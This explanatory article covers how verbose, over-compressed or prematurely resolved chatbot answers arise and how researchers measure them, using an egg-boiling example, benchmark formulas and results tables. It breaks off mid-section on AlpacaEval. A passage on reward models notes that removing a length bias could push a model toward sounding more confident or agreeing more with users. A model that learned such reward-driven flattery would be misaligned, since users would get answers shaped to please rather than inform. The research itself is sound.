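# Measuring verbosity and over-explanation in language model answers, and their effects on users

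## What makes an answer too long, too compressed or too quick to settle on one meaning?

A chatbot's answer can be true in every sentence and still serve the reader badly. It may continue well past the point where the reader had what they needed, which is called verbosity. It may pack so much into so few words that the reader has to work out what it means, which is over-compression. Or it may address one reading of an unclear question without indicating that there were others, which is premature resolution. Researchers study these faults partly by examining texts and partly by testing readers. Examining a text doesn't by itself show how it affects readers, since a long answer may do no harm and a short one may mislead.

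### Where the style of an answer comes from

A language model is a program that predicts text. It works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and at each point it computes how probable every possible next token is. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on turning such programs into assistants, writes the probability of a whole sequence as a product:

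P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The text a user types is the prompt, and the model continues from it one token at a time, choosing among candidate tokens. TWiT's *Here's Why AI Sounds So Generic* (2026) compares this choice to rolling weighted dice. The show's presenter, Mikah Sargent, tested this in fresh ChatGPT chats. The model answered Canberra all five times he asked for the capital of Australia, but its wording varied a little when he asked five times for a text message cancelling dinner.

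Nothing in next-token prediction guarantees that the output will be an answer. Lambert gives the example of a Llama 3.1 model, fresh from this basic training, and the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush's name and kept going, through the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3, a model with further training, replied in two sentences: Bush was president, and his two terms ran from January 2001 to January 2009. (The second sentence is already more than the question asked for.)

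The further training has two main parts. In the first, developers show the model many examples of questions with good answers, from which it learns the question-and-answer format. The second is preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. Developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers, then adjust the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the simplest version, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) works through, each generated answer has a weight equal to its reward, so better-scoring answers have more influence on the model's training.

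Lambert explains that training on examples pushes the model towards particular tokens, while preference training indicates which complete response is better. Preference training therefore has a strong effect on style, because tone, layout and length are all properties of the complete response. Lambert prints two explanations of the method, one from a Tülu 3 model before preference training and one from a model after it. The earlier model wrote four plain paragraphs. The later one wrote numbered lists with bold labels and separate parts on applications and challenges. Its answer was much longer, though Lambert finds the information similar, and this was with a variant of the training meant to control length. Part of the reason is length bias, the tendency of human raters, reward models and model judges to prefer the longer of two equally good answers.

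Models can also become less verbose. 爱范儿's *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis on Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Its answers were 43% shorter than its predecessor's. In a test of default style, with 900 questions and no special instructions, it rose from the 36th to the 86th percentile for putting the answer first and fell from the 96th to the 47th for richness of information. These figures describe the text of the answers and don't show whether readers benefited.

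### One question about an egg

Suppose someone types "How long do I cook an egg?" They have not mentioned the method or how firm they want the yolk. A decent reply would be:

> If you're boiling it, about 6 minutes in boiling water for a runny yolk, or 10 to 12 for a firm one.

That answer is 22 words long. The opening "if" makes clear that the times don't apply to fried eggs, and the rest covers the two results that most people want from a boiled egg. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) calls a reply like this the minimal sufficient answer, which is the shortest response that is still correct, clear and enough for a typical user. Any length beyond that is excess length.

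Here is the same reply with padding:

> Great question! Cooking an egg perfectly is easier than you might think. The time depends on the egg's size, its starting temperature and your altitude, since water boils at a lower temperature higher up. If you're boiling it, about 6 minutes in boiling water for a runny yolk, or 10 to 12 for a firm one. Very fresh eggs can be harder to peel. Eggs are also an excellent source of protein. Enjoy your egg!

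The answer has 75 words, and the useful sentence is in the middle. Verbosity means using more words than the reader needs to get a correct and clear answer. Some of the extra words here, such as the greeting and the send-off, add no information. Over-explanation means adding true content that the reader didn't need, such as background, caveats or extra examples. The remarks on altitude, peeling and protein are over-explanation, since they are true and might be useful to somebody. An editor will find them harder to cut than the greeting because each sentence can be justified on its own.

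Now a version by someone in a great hurry:

> Boil: SB 6, HB 10–12 (lg, RT; +1 ex-fridge; adj. alt.), then IB.

This is about two thirds as long as the decent reply, counted in characters, and it holds more information. A cook who reads SB and HB as soft-boiled and hard-boiled, RT as room temperature and IB as ice bath loses nothing. Anyone else has to work out the abbreviations and guess the missing unit for the six. Over-compression is shortening a text until the reader must reconstruct missing steps, definitions or qualifications. Abbreviations are only its crudest form. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) found that AI models overuse grammatical constructions that readers are known to process slowly, such as nouns used as verbs. They connect this to training for mathematics, code and reasoning, where they see "a pressure for information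 density rather than successful communication" (quoted in Physics arXiv Blog, 2026, *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why*).

The last reply is the shortest:

> Ten minutes.

Premature resolution is answering one interpretation of an ambiguous question without asking which was meant or saying that others exist. If someone asks how long to cook an egg, "ten minutes" is fine for a hard-boiled egg, but too long for an egg in a hot frying pan or for a boiled egg with a runny yolk. It would be a mistake to treat premature resolution as a mild case of brevity.

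A reader who can't decode "SB 6" knows that something is missing, but a reader of "Ten minutes" doesn't find out that the model assumed a hard-boiled egg until they eat it. Adding words doesn't necessarily fix this: a 500-word guide to hard-boiling would have the same fault, while "Ten minutes, if you're hard-boiling it" would not. The model could also ask a clarifying question before it answers, such as "Boiled or fried?" The user then has to reply before getting an answer, which for an egg may be more trouble than it saves.

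### Why shorter is not the same as better

"Ten minutes" has no surplus words, so counting them would rank it level with the decent reply. Real output goes wrong in a similar way. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026), which presents a method called MinimalLM for curbing verbosity, describes a request to explain the base rate fallacy (ignoring how common a thing is in general when judging one instance) and list five examples of how politicians use it. Mistral-7B, a small language model, wrote 618 tokens by default. MinimalLM shortened the answer by about a third whether its guardrails were on or off. With them off, the answer stopped at 390 tokens, halfway through a sentence in the third example. With them on, it gave all five examples in 421 tokens.

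The right length also depends on who is reading and why. In an answer about boiling food, a sentence about altitude is useful to a reader in La Paz, where water boils at about 88 °C and food takes longer to cook, but it is padding for a reader in Amsterdam. Borisov and colleagues met the same difficulty while building YapBench, their test of excess length, and removed or rewrote questions on which reviewers kept disagreeing about the minimal answer.

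Developers have struggled to write rules for this. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* (thezvi) lists asking clarifying questions when necessary and being "thorough but efficient" among the defaults in an early version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. These defaults give very little guidance on any particular answer. In a later version, OpenAI (2025) used a request for code to show why defaults matter, since without more context it is unclear whether the user wants a detailed explanation or just code that runs. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the October 2026 revision dropped most of the style rules. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI asks models to understand what people intend as well as the specific instructions they give. That leaves the choice of length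 largely to the model's judgment, so measuring the results matters more.

Verbosity, over-compression and premature resolution are faults in the answer a user reads, so measurements of them have to separate that answer from any reasoning that comes before it. Many current models reason before they answer, and the user often sees none of this reasoning or only a summary. Figures for total output can therefore mislead. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* rates that model "very verbose" because it generated 275 million tokens on the firm's benchmark suite, against a median of 72.8 million, yet this is the model whose answers had shrunk by 43%. Both findings can be true because much of the total is probably reasoning, as almost four minutes pass at this setting before the first token of the answer appears. The total is relevant to cost and waiting time, but hardly at all to how much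 a person has to read.

### What an answer does to its reader

Studies of users measure several outcomes. Comprehension is whether readers can correctly restate or apply what the answer told them. Confidence is how sure they feel that the answer is right. Self-reported trust is the attitude towards the model that they report to researchers. Reliance is whether they adopt, change or ignore the answer. Time covers both reading the answer and doing the rest of the task. Task accuracy is whether the result of the task is correct.

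Trust and reliance are different things, and researchers measure them differently. They measure trust with questionnaires. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) surveyed 1,000 people in the United States, with items such as "I tend to trust LLMs more than other people." One of the two factors it found is labelled "reliance", but it is still based on what people reported about themselves. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) measures reliance through behaviour, such as whether users adopt the AI's advice. Users over-rely on a model when they accept a wrong answer, and under-rely on it when they leave good help unused.

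People's trust in AI and their reliance on it can differ because they have different causes. For example, a cook who thinks chatbots make things up may still use one's boiling time for an egg because checking it isn't worth the effort. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) interviewed students and had them think aloud as they compared answers from AI and from people. The students expressed low trust in AI, complaining of invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but they still relied on it heavily. The researchers suggest that trust depended on how competent the students thought a source was, while reliance depended on social factors, which favoured AI over human experts. Interviews like these are useful for finding people's reasons, but they are a poor way to measure how common a pattern is.

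Cognitive load is the demand that a task or text places on working memory, the limited store in which people hold what they are thinking about. John Sweller developed the idea in educational psychology in the 1980s. The padded egg answer can raise the load because the reader has to sort the useful sentence from its neighbours, and the telegraphic one can raise it because the reader has to keep "lg", "RT" and "+1" in mind while decoding them.

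Borisov and colleagues count higher cognitive load among the costs of unnecessary text. Their own instrument counts characters rather than measuring cognitive load, so they cite Chou and Hsu (2021), who found that lower cognitive load in chatbot conversations was associated with more positive attitudes among users. This association has several possible explanations. Easy conversations may make people like a chatbot, people who already like it may find conversations with it easier, or people with simple questions may find the conversation both easier and more pleasant.

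An experiment can separate these possibilities. The researcher writes a short and a long version of the same answer, randomly assigns each reader to one, and compares what the readers understand or do. Random assignment should even out differences in the readers' questions, skill and prior opinions. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that records of everyday use capture the mixed conditions in which people use these systems, though they show what users type next and mostly miss what users privately believe or later decide.

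Even a randomised comparison may not isolate the effect of length, because added text can change other things about an answer. Adding "Great question!" to the egg answer also changes its tone, and adding the sentence about altitude also gives readers more information. If readers trust the answer more with the altitude sentence, the reason could be the extra length or the extra information.

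## How is excess length measured?

A word count alone doesn't show whether a model writes too much, because questions differ in how many words they need. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) ran 12 language models on five collections of factual questions with reference answers, most of them written by people. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers averaged 78 tokens on one collection, Dolly, six times the average of 13 on another, TweetQA. But the reference answers averaged 68 tokens for Dolly and only 4 for TweetQA, so the model was close to the reference length on Dolly and wrote more than three times the reference length on TweetQA.

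A useful measure of excess length needs something to compare the answer with. Researchers have used reference answers, compressed copies of the answer, fixed length limits and raters' judgments. Most of these methods can't distinguish a concise answer from an inadequate one.

### Counting characters beyond a baseline

YapBench, which Borisov and colleagues published in January 2026, compares each answer with a baseline, a minimal sufficient answer that the researchers wrote in advance. It has 304 English prompts, all chosen so that a short reply is enough.

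Category A has 60 prompts that give the model little or nothing to act on, such as "...", "42" or "fix this". The baseline is a brief clarifying question or, for a message like "thanks", an acknowledgment. Category B has 126 factual questions with one stable answer, and the baseline is a word, a number or a short phrase. Category C has 118 requests for a single line of code, and the baseline is that line, such as the 14-character command `wc -l file.txt` for "Count lines in file.txt using wc".

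The researchers edited each baseline until removing anything more would have made it wrong or unclear. Where several short answers would do, they chose the most usual one. They measure length in characters because different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and they leave out formatting marks and any reasoning that the provider reports separately. The score for one answer is:

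YapScore = max(0, L − B)

L is the length of the model's answer and B is the length of the baseline. For "Who wrote 1984?" the baseline is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters including the space. The answer "George Orwell wrote 1984." has 25, so its YapScore is 12. Because of the "max", an answer shorter than the baseline scores 0 instead of a negative number.

To sum up a model, the researchers take its median YapScore in each category and average the three:

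YapIndex = (median A + median B + median C) / 3

GPT-5.2's medians are 190, 49.5 and 21, which average to an index of 86.8. Using medians keeps a few very long answers from dominating the result. Equal weights keep the factual questions from counting twice as much as the unclear prompts because there are about twice as many of them.

A companion measure, YapTax, converts the excess into money:

YapTax = 1,000 × the average of [max(0, T − T₀) × p]

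Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, T₀ is the number in the baseline and p is the model's price per token, so YapTax is the cost of the surplus tokens over 1,000 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest YapTax, at $2.71. GPT-4 had the third-lowest YapIndex of all the models but the ninth-highest YapTax, at $1.39, because its tokens were expensive.

A different set of 304 prompts might have produced a different ranking, so Borisov and colleagues use a bootstrap to estimate how much each model's index would vary. They draw a new set of prompts at random from each category, putting each prompt back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They then recalculate the index, and repeat the procedure 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval, and the figure after the ± sign is half its width. GPT-5.2's index, for example, is 86.8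 ± 16.7.

### What 76 models scored

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, came first. These are the results for it and six others, in characters beyond the baseline:

| Model | YapIndex | A: unclear input | B: factual question | C: one line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 ± 4.8 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 70.2 ± 15 | 55.5 | 153.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 ± 16.7 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
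| GPT-5 | 100.7 ± 22.8 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 167.2 ± 16.6 | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 539.8 ± 98.2 | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 ± 487.2 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

The category medians are more informative than the index. GPT-5 gave the shortest factual answers but wrote at length when the prompt was unclear, while GPT-4o kept its answers fairly short in every category except code. When the prompt was only "42", Gemini 3 Flash's answer mentioned *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the atomic number of molybdenum, the angle of a rainbow and the baseball player Jackie Robinson.

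Turning on a model's reasoning mode had no consistent effect on the visible answer. It left Claude Opus 4.5 almost unchanged (97 without, 99.2 with), halved DeepSeek V3.2's index and tripled Qwen-Plus's. Some of the ranks are also unreliable. GLM-4.7 came fourth with 66.3 ± 40.8, an interval that includes the score of the model ten places below it.

Borisov and colleagues also plotted the index against release date for 57 models and found a slight rise, with a correlation of 0.21. Release date accounts for about 4% of the variation in the index. With so few models, a standard calculation puts the true correlation between about −0.05 and 0.45, so the rise could easily be chance. We can fairly conclude that models hadn't become much more concise by the end of 2025, but not that they had become wordier.

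GPT-3.5 Turbo's brevity seems to be real, since Poddar and colleagues also found it using quite different questions. Its answers averaged 1.1 to 3.3 times the length of the reference answers, depending on the collection, compared with 1.8 to 6.3 times for the newer GPT-4o mini. GPT-3.5 Turbo may no longer rank first, though, because the published table stops at models available at the end of 2025. Newer models are added to a live online leaderboard, so the table does not cover models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

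### Is YapBench a fair test?

The baselines come from internal review, so they reflect what a small team considered sufficient. This hardly matters for most prompts. The paper gives the baseline for the freezing point of water as "0°C" in one table and "0" in another, but that is a difference of two characters, and many models exceed the baseline by hundreds. Small scores deserve little attention, though, because many people wouldn't regard the last 12 characters of "George Orwell wrote 1984." as a fault.

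A bigger gap is that YapBench doesn't check whether answers are correct. If a model wrongly answered "Ray Bradbury" to "Who wrote 1984?", it would get a perfect score of 0 because the answer has only 12 characters. Borisov and colleagues reply that the factual and coding prompts are too easy for almost any model to get wrong. That is reasonable for the core answer, but the surplus text can be wrong too. In one of their examples, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly names Mercury as the smallest planet and gives its diameter as 4,879 km. It then falsely adds that Pluto, at 2,377 km, is larger, and YapScore counts those characters as it would if the claim were true.

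The benchmark also has no control set of questions for which users want detail, though the researchers plan to add one. Until then, a model that answered every question in five words, even a request to explain a mortgage, would score very well. YapBench alone can't show whether GPT-3.5 Turbo adjusts its length to the question or is terse on every question. The Dolly figures suggest that it adjusts, because its answers were about six times as long on Dolly as on TweetQA, where the reference answers were also much shorter.

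### Compressing and labelling the answer

Someone has to write a baseline for every question, which is impractical for the millions of questions that people put to a working chatbot. ConCISE, a method that Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, developed at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, uses the answer itself as the reference. A language model produces three shorter versions of it: a summary in new words, a selection of the most relevant sentences, and a copy without the inessential words. A model then checks whether each version keeps the meaning and every name, date and place. The score is the average share of the answer that remains:

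ConCISE = (S/A + E/A + R/A) / 3

A is the number of words in the answer, and S, E and R are the numbers in the summary, the selection and the pruned copy. If a 100-word answer shrinks to 40, 50 and 60 words, it scores 0.5. A score near 1 means that there was almost nothing to cut. (The paper's text defines S, E and R as the number of words removed, but that would give the wordiest answers the highest scores and contradict its results.)

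To test ConCISE, Ghafari and colleagues took answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o write a wordier version of each, with repetition and filler but no new facts. Three people then judged how concise the answers were. The rank correlation between ConCISE's scores and the human ratings was between 0.47 and 0.63, depending on which model did the compressing. When people compared two answers, ConCISE scored the same one as more concise 90% to 94% of the time. Asking a GPT model which answer was more concise matched people's choices only 39% of the time, which is worse than chance.

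Counting words might have matched the 94%, because the wordy versions were longer by design, but Ghafari and colleagues don't report that comparison. Their test also covers only repetition and filler, not over-explanation. When asked for the largest planet, Gemini 3 Pro named Jupiter and added its mass, its diameter and the number of Earths that would fit inside. YapBench counts everything after "Jupiter" as excess. ConCISE could rate the same answer as fairly concise, because the added facts are already compact and a compression that has to preserve the answer's meaning may keep them. ConCISE could also penalize necessary text. Ghafari and colleagues warn that a bank's regulatory disclosures can look redundant and still be essential.

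Poddar and colleagues labelled each part of an answer by what it contributes. They read 300 answers to work out six categories, then labelled 500 more by hand.

| Category | Example | Share of text |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal answer | "Paris", for the capital of France | about 42% |
| Additional helpful information | Paris is a centre of art and culture | about 21% |
| Irrelevant information | A remark on American recipes after naming Columbus | about 18% |
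| Reasoning or explanation | The steps for adding 2 and 2 | about 11.5% |
| Conversational enhancement | "I hope that helps!" | about 5% |
| Redundant information | A summary of what the answer has just stated | the remaining 2% or so |

The 42% figure shouldn't be taken as typical of commercial chatbots. Much of the irrelevant text came from the Phi-3 and Llama 3 models, whereas most of what the GPT models wrote was the minimal answer. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, averaged more than 1,200 tokens on every collection, even where the reference answers averaged 4. That looks like a failure to stop rather than a habit of explaining too much.

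The labels show what kind of excess an answer contains, which a character count can't do, but labeling takes a lot of work. Two researchers who labeled the same 50 answers had an agreement score of 0.764, where 1 is perfect. They disagreed mainly about what was redundant. GPT-4o, given a detailed description of the categories, scored only 0.391.

Poddar and colleagues then tried to shorten the answers. Cutting them off early risked losing the useful part, which didn't come first in about 19% of the labelled answers. Adding instructions worked better: "Answer briefly" reduced length by about 38% on average, and "Only provide the minimal answer" by about 60%. For example, when asked how many metres there are in 29 cm, Gemma 2 originally explained the conversion, but with the stricter instruction it wrote only "0.29".

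They report that this preserved or improved quality as measured by ROUGE-L, which scores how closely an answer's wording matches a reference. ROUGE-L combines precision, the share of the answer that matches the reference, with recall, the share of the reference that appears in the answer. Deleting surplus words raises precision almost automatically, so part of the improvement only reflects the shorter answers. Recall, which better shows what the answers lost, fell slightly.

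### Fixed limits

For a company that pays for computing time, the concern is the occasional very long answer. In *BenchOverflow*, Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026) gave nine models prompts that invite such answers, including requests for 1,250 riddles and for every integer that fits in 32 bits. They stopped each answer at 5,000 tokens. Their main measure, the cap-saturation rate, is the percentage of answers that pass a threshold of 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 tokens. Each model answered 100 prompts of each kind four times, so if 100 of those 400 answers passed 1,000 tokens, the rate at that threshold would be 25%.

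Models often reached the limit when prompts explicitly demanded extreme length, but rarely passed any threshold on ordinary prompts. These results measure exposure to runaway costs more than verbosity, since a model that writes 1,250 riddles on request is doing what the user asked.

A second experiment by Feiglin and colleagues is more directly relevant to excess length. They added a reminder to be concise and avoid "unnecessary elaboration" to ordinary prompts, and had a model judge whether each reply was a full answer, a partial answer or no answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies shrank from an average of 647 tokens to 51, but the share of full answers fell from 93.2% to 54.8%. Claude Sonnet's replies shrank from 310 tokens to 112, and its share of full answers fell from 90.2% to 76.8%. GPT-5 shortened its output by about 30% with no drop in full answers, though its token counts (1,933 before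 and 1,365 after) probably include hidden reasoning.

Gemini's result would look very good if length were the only measure, but its share of full answers fell by 38 percentage points. Length bias in the judge may explain some of that drop. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the drop is large and the researchers found high agreement when they had people check 100 of the judgments.

A length limit can also be part of a quality score. HealthBench Professional, an OpenAI test of medical answers, deducts 0.0000294 from the score for every character beyond 2,000, according to *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system built from several AI agents. The system's developers cut its average answer from 4,383 characters to 2,789, which for answers of those lengths reduces the deduction from 0.070 to 0.023. Shortening an answer this much raises its score only if it loses less than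 0.047 in medical quality, which discourages developers from removing a drug dose to save space. But the 2,000-character allowance is the same for simple questions and complicated cases.

### Asking people to judge

People can judge whether an answer is too long for its question without comparing it to a written baseline. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset Nvidia built to train reward models, at least three people rated each of 21,362 answers. One of the scales runs from 0 for succinct to 4 for verbose, "given what the prompt requested". In one example from the instructions, the prompt asks whether a paragraph contains religious comments, yes or no. "No" scores 0, and "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" scores 2. Raters agreed less on verbosity (0.54) than on helpfulness (0.71), on a measure where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect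 agreement.

On this scale, 0 means that the answer is as concise as it can be, and the middle means average length. Neither end is necessarily a fault, so the ratings measure where an answer falls between short and long, not whether its length was right. A later version in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which runs from 1 to 5 and describes 3 as "intermediate length", has the same limitation.

A scale with "just right" in the middle would measure excess length directly. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) includes one, though it wasn't planned. Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly revised the instructions that a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, used to predict HelpSteer2 ratings. Opus misread the rating scale and wrote a new one, in which 2 means an appropriate length, 0 and 1 mean too brief, and 3 and 4 mean too wordy.

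The smaller model had trouble applying the "just right" scale. It gave 0 to an answer that had failed to carry out a requested rewrite, a serious failure but not one of length. It gave 3 to an answer about a chemical symbol that added facts about silicon. The human rating was 2, so Opus changed the instructions to count extra relevant facts as appropriate. After that change, the scale largely stopped detecting over-explanation. After five rounds, the model's predictions for new answers had a mean squared error of 0.81. Predicting 2 every time would have given about 0.57, judging by the spread of the HelpSteer2 ratings. This isn't a fair trial of the "just right" scale, because the human raters had used a different one.

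In *When LLMs Over-Answer*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 19 engineers 363 questions about the languages used to design computer chips, each with a model's answer and the accepted answer from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. The engineers found unnecessary background, summaries or digressions in 69.1% of the model answers and 5.8% of the human ones. They knew which answers came from the model, which may have widened the gap. They still found the model's answer more readable for 58.3% of the questions and the human's for 35.1%, so a reader who calls an answer verbose doesn't necessarily dislike it.

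Hu and colleagues also checked whether the model's answer covered the core of the accepted one, and in 49% of cases it did not fully cover it. An answer can evidently be both padded and incomplete, which a single scale from too short to too long cannot represent.

### A padded answer and a bare one

The padded reply about boiling an egg has 406 characters, and its useful sentence has 100. The table compares the padded reply with the reply "Ten minutes." The scores on the two rating scales are estimates.

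| Measure | Padded reply | "Ten minutes." |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | 75 | 2 |
| YapScore, with the useful sentence as baseline | 306 | 0 |
| ConCISE | between about 0.3 and 0.8 | about 1 |
| Share of minimal answer | 29% | 100% |
| Longer than 1,000 tokens? | no | no |
| HelpSteer2 scale | 3 or 4 (long) | 0 (succinct) |
| "Just right" scale | 3 or 4 (too wordy) | 0 or 1 (too brief) |

The ConCISE score varies with what the compressing model removes as inessential. If it removes only the small talk, 60 of the reply's 75 words remain and the score is 0.8. If it also removes the facts about altitude, peeling and protein, 22 words remain and the score is 0.29. The cap-saturation rate does not detect any of the padding, because the reply is far below the lowest threshold.

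"Ten minutes." gets the best possible result, or close to it, on every measure except the "just right" scale. Its share of minimal answer is perfect because Poddar and colleagues put the core answer in that category whether or not it is right. A check for missing content would catch the problem, since Hu's engineers or Feiglin's model judge could compare "Ten minutes." with the 22-word reply and mark it as a partial answer. The "just right" scale has no reference answer, so it works only if the rater notices what is missing. A rater who was picturing a hard-boiled egg would probably give "Ten minutes." a 2.

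## Why do models write more than the question needs?

Researchers have two main explanations for excess length. One is length bias, the tendency of people and models to pick the longer of two answers, because developers train models on those choices. The other is that models pad their answers when they are uncertain. Both explanations could be true, since a model could learn in training to write long answers and write the longest ones when it is uncertain.

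### Do raters and judges prefer longer answers?

A preference for longer answers is a bias only if the longer answers are no better, so the bias is hard to demonstrate. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had a small chatbot write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a request for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. GPT-4 then judged pairs of answers to the same prompt in both orders, and the researchers recorded a draw unless it chose the same answer both times. When one answer was much longer than the other, GPT-4 almost always chose it, but this may be because the longer answers were better.

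Saito and colleagues used a dataset in which people had already chosen between pairs of answers. GPT-4 mostly agreed with people when they had chosen the longer answer, but much less when they had chosen the shorter one. The people also tended to choose longer answers, so GPT-4 seems to have had a stronger version of the same tendency.

Other early work found excess length in mathematics. In *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2024) wrote questions that need no calculation. (A question of this kind might be "Ann has five apples. How many apples does Ann have?") Llama 2 models and Claude 2 still tended to produce long calculations. Borisov and colleagues describe tests from the same period in which GPT-4, standing in for a reward model, preferred long answers even when they were wrong. Training on such rewards would encourage a model to calculate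 even when the question doesn't require it.

Those models are now old, and the recent evidence on model judges conflicts. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges 50 pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score, which runs from −1 to +1, is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including the same five, on various models' answers to the questions in MT-Bench, a standard test set. They measured the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict.

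| Judge | Preference for the expanded answer (Soumik) | Correlation of length with verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

Three of these judges have a clear length bias by Soumik's measure but none by the other measure. This is probably due in part to the answers being compared. Two MT-Bench answers can differ in correctness, tone and layout as well as length, and those differences may outweigh the effect of length on a judge's choice. Soumik's pairs differ in little besides length, so they are a better test of length bias itself.

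The near-zero correlations are also a little odd, because even an unbiased judge might show some correlation. People usually prefer longer answers, and Norman and colleagues found that their judges matched the human choice on 79% to 85% of the pairs where people had a preference. But 50 pairs is a small sample, and Claude's score of −0.12 is a net difference of only six pairs, which could be chance.

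Soumik also checked whether the judges took content into account. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Formatting had an even larger effect than length. Four of the five strongly preferred answers with headings, bullet points and the like to plain prose with the same content, while two human annotators chose the formatted version only 57% of the time.

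Length bias also appears in summarisation. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four judges compare the results. Where a judge picked a winner, the longer summary won 74% of the time, although the winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. After the models redrafted each summary until it was about a tenth as long as its article, the longer summary won 57% of the time. Redrafting can also change what a summary includes, but the drop is large for such a small change in word count.

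### A test on lawyers

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative recent test on people. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and practising lawyers chose between them. The better answer was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a lawyer who chose it might have been responding to its quality or its length.

To separate the two, the researchers kept the better answer and had Claude rewrite the weaker one to be longer than the better one by the same margin it had been shorter. If the better answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, for example, the new version would have about 1,300. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of these altered pairs. They had chosen the better answer 70.3% of the time before the change and chose it 43.7% of the time afterward.

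A simple model splits the lawyers' preference into a part Q that stays with quality and a part L that follows length:

before: 0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

after: 0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

Subtracting one equation from the other gives L = 0.133, and adding them gives Q = 0.07. About two thirds of the lawyers' original preference for the better answer was therefore associated with its length. The estimate is rough, since the 95% confidence interval for the fall in preference runs from 11 to 41 percentage points. Yang and colleagues also warn that L isn't purely bias, because the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis.

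Other preference data also show a tendency to choose longer answers, though it is often weak. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, a 2026 analysis of human preference data, the chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the preferred answers to clinical questions were longer, and that preference was negatively associated with safety ratings.

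### How the preference gets into the model

A reward model learns from such choices, so it can pick up the same preference. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, asked GPT-4 for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to the same questions and scored them with ten reward models. The concise answers averaged 1.2, the ordinary ones 3.2 and the detailed ones 4.1, and all ten models ranked them in that order.

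More recent reward models still show a moderate link between answer length and score. *PIKA* (2025) examined 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each and found a correlation of 0.31. The reward model chose the longest candidate for 30.8% of the prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 on a standard test, even though the developers had trained the models to have no length bias. A further correction raised one of these correlations from 0.37 to 0.44. If better answers also tend to be longer, these correlations can't show how much of the score is bias.

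Training on preferences makes models write more. Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of the open model Tülu 2 with and without direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. The versions with this training wrote answers 39% to 45% longer.

Removing length from the reward may not be enough to fix the problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several misleading features at once, so correcting one can redirect training towards another. If a developer stopped rewarding length, for example, a model might learn to sound more confident or to agree more with the user.

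### The length-controlled win rate

Length bias also distorts the rankings that developers use to compare models. In AlpacaEval, one such ranking, a model answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer.

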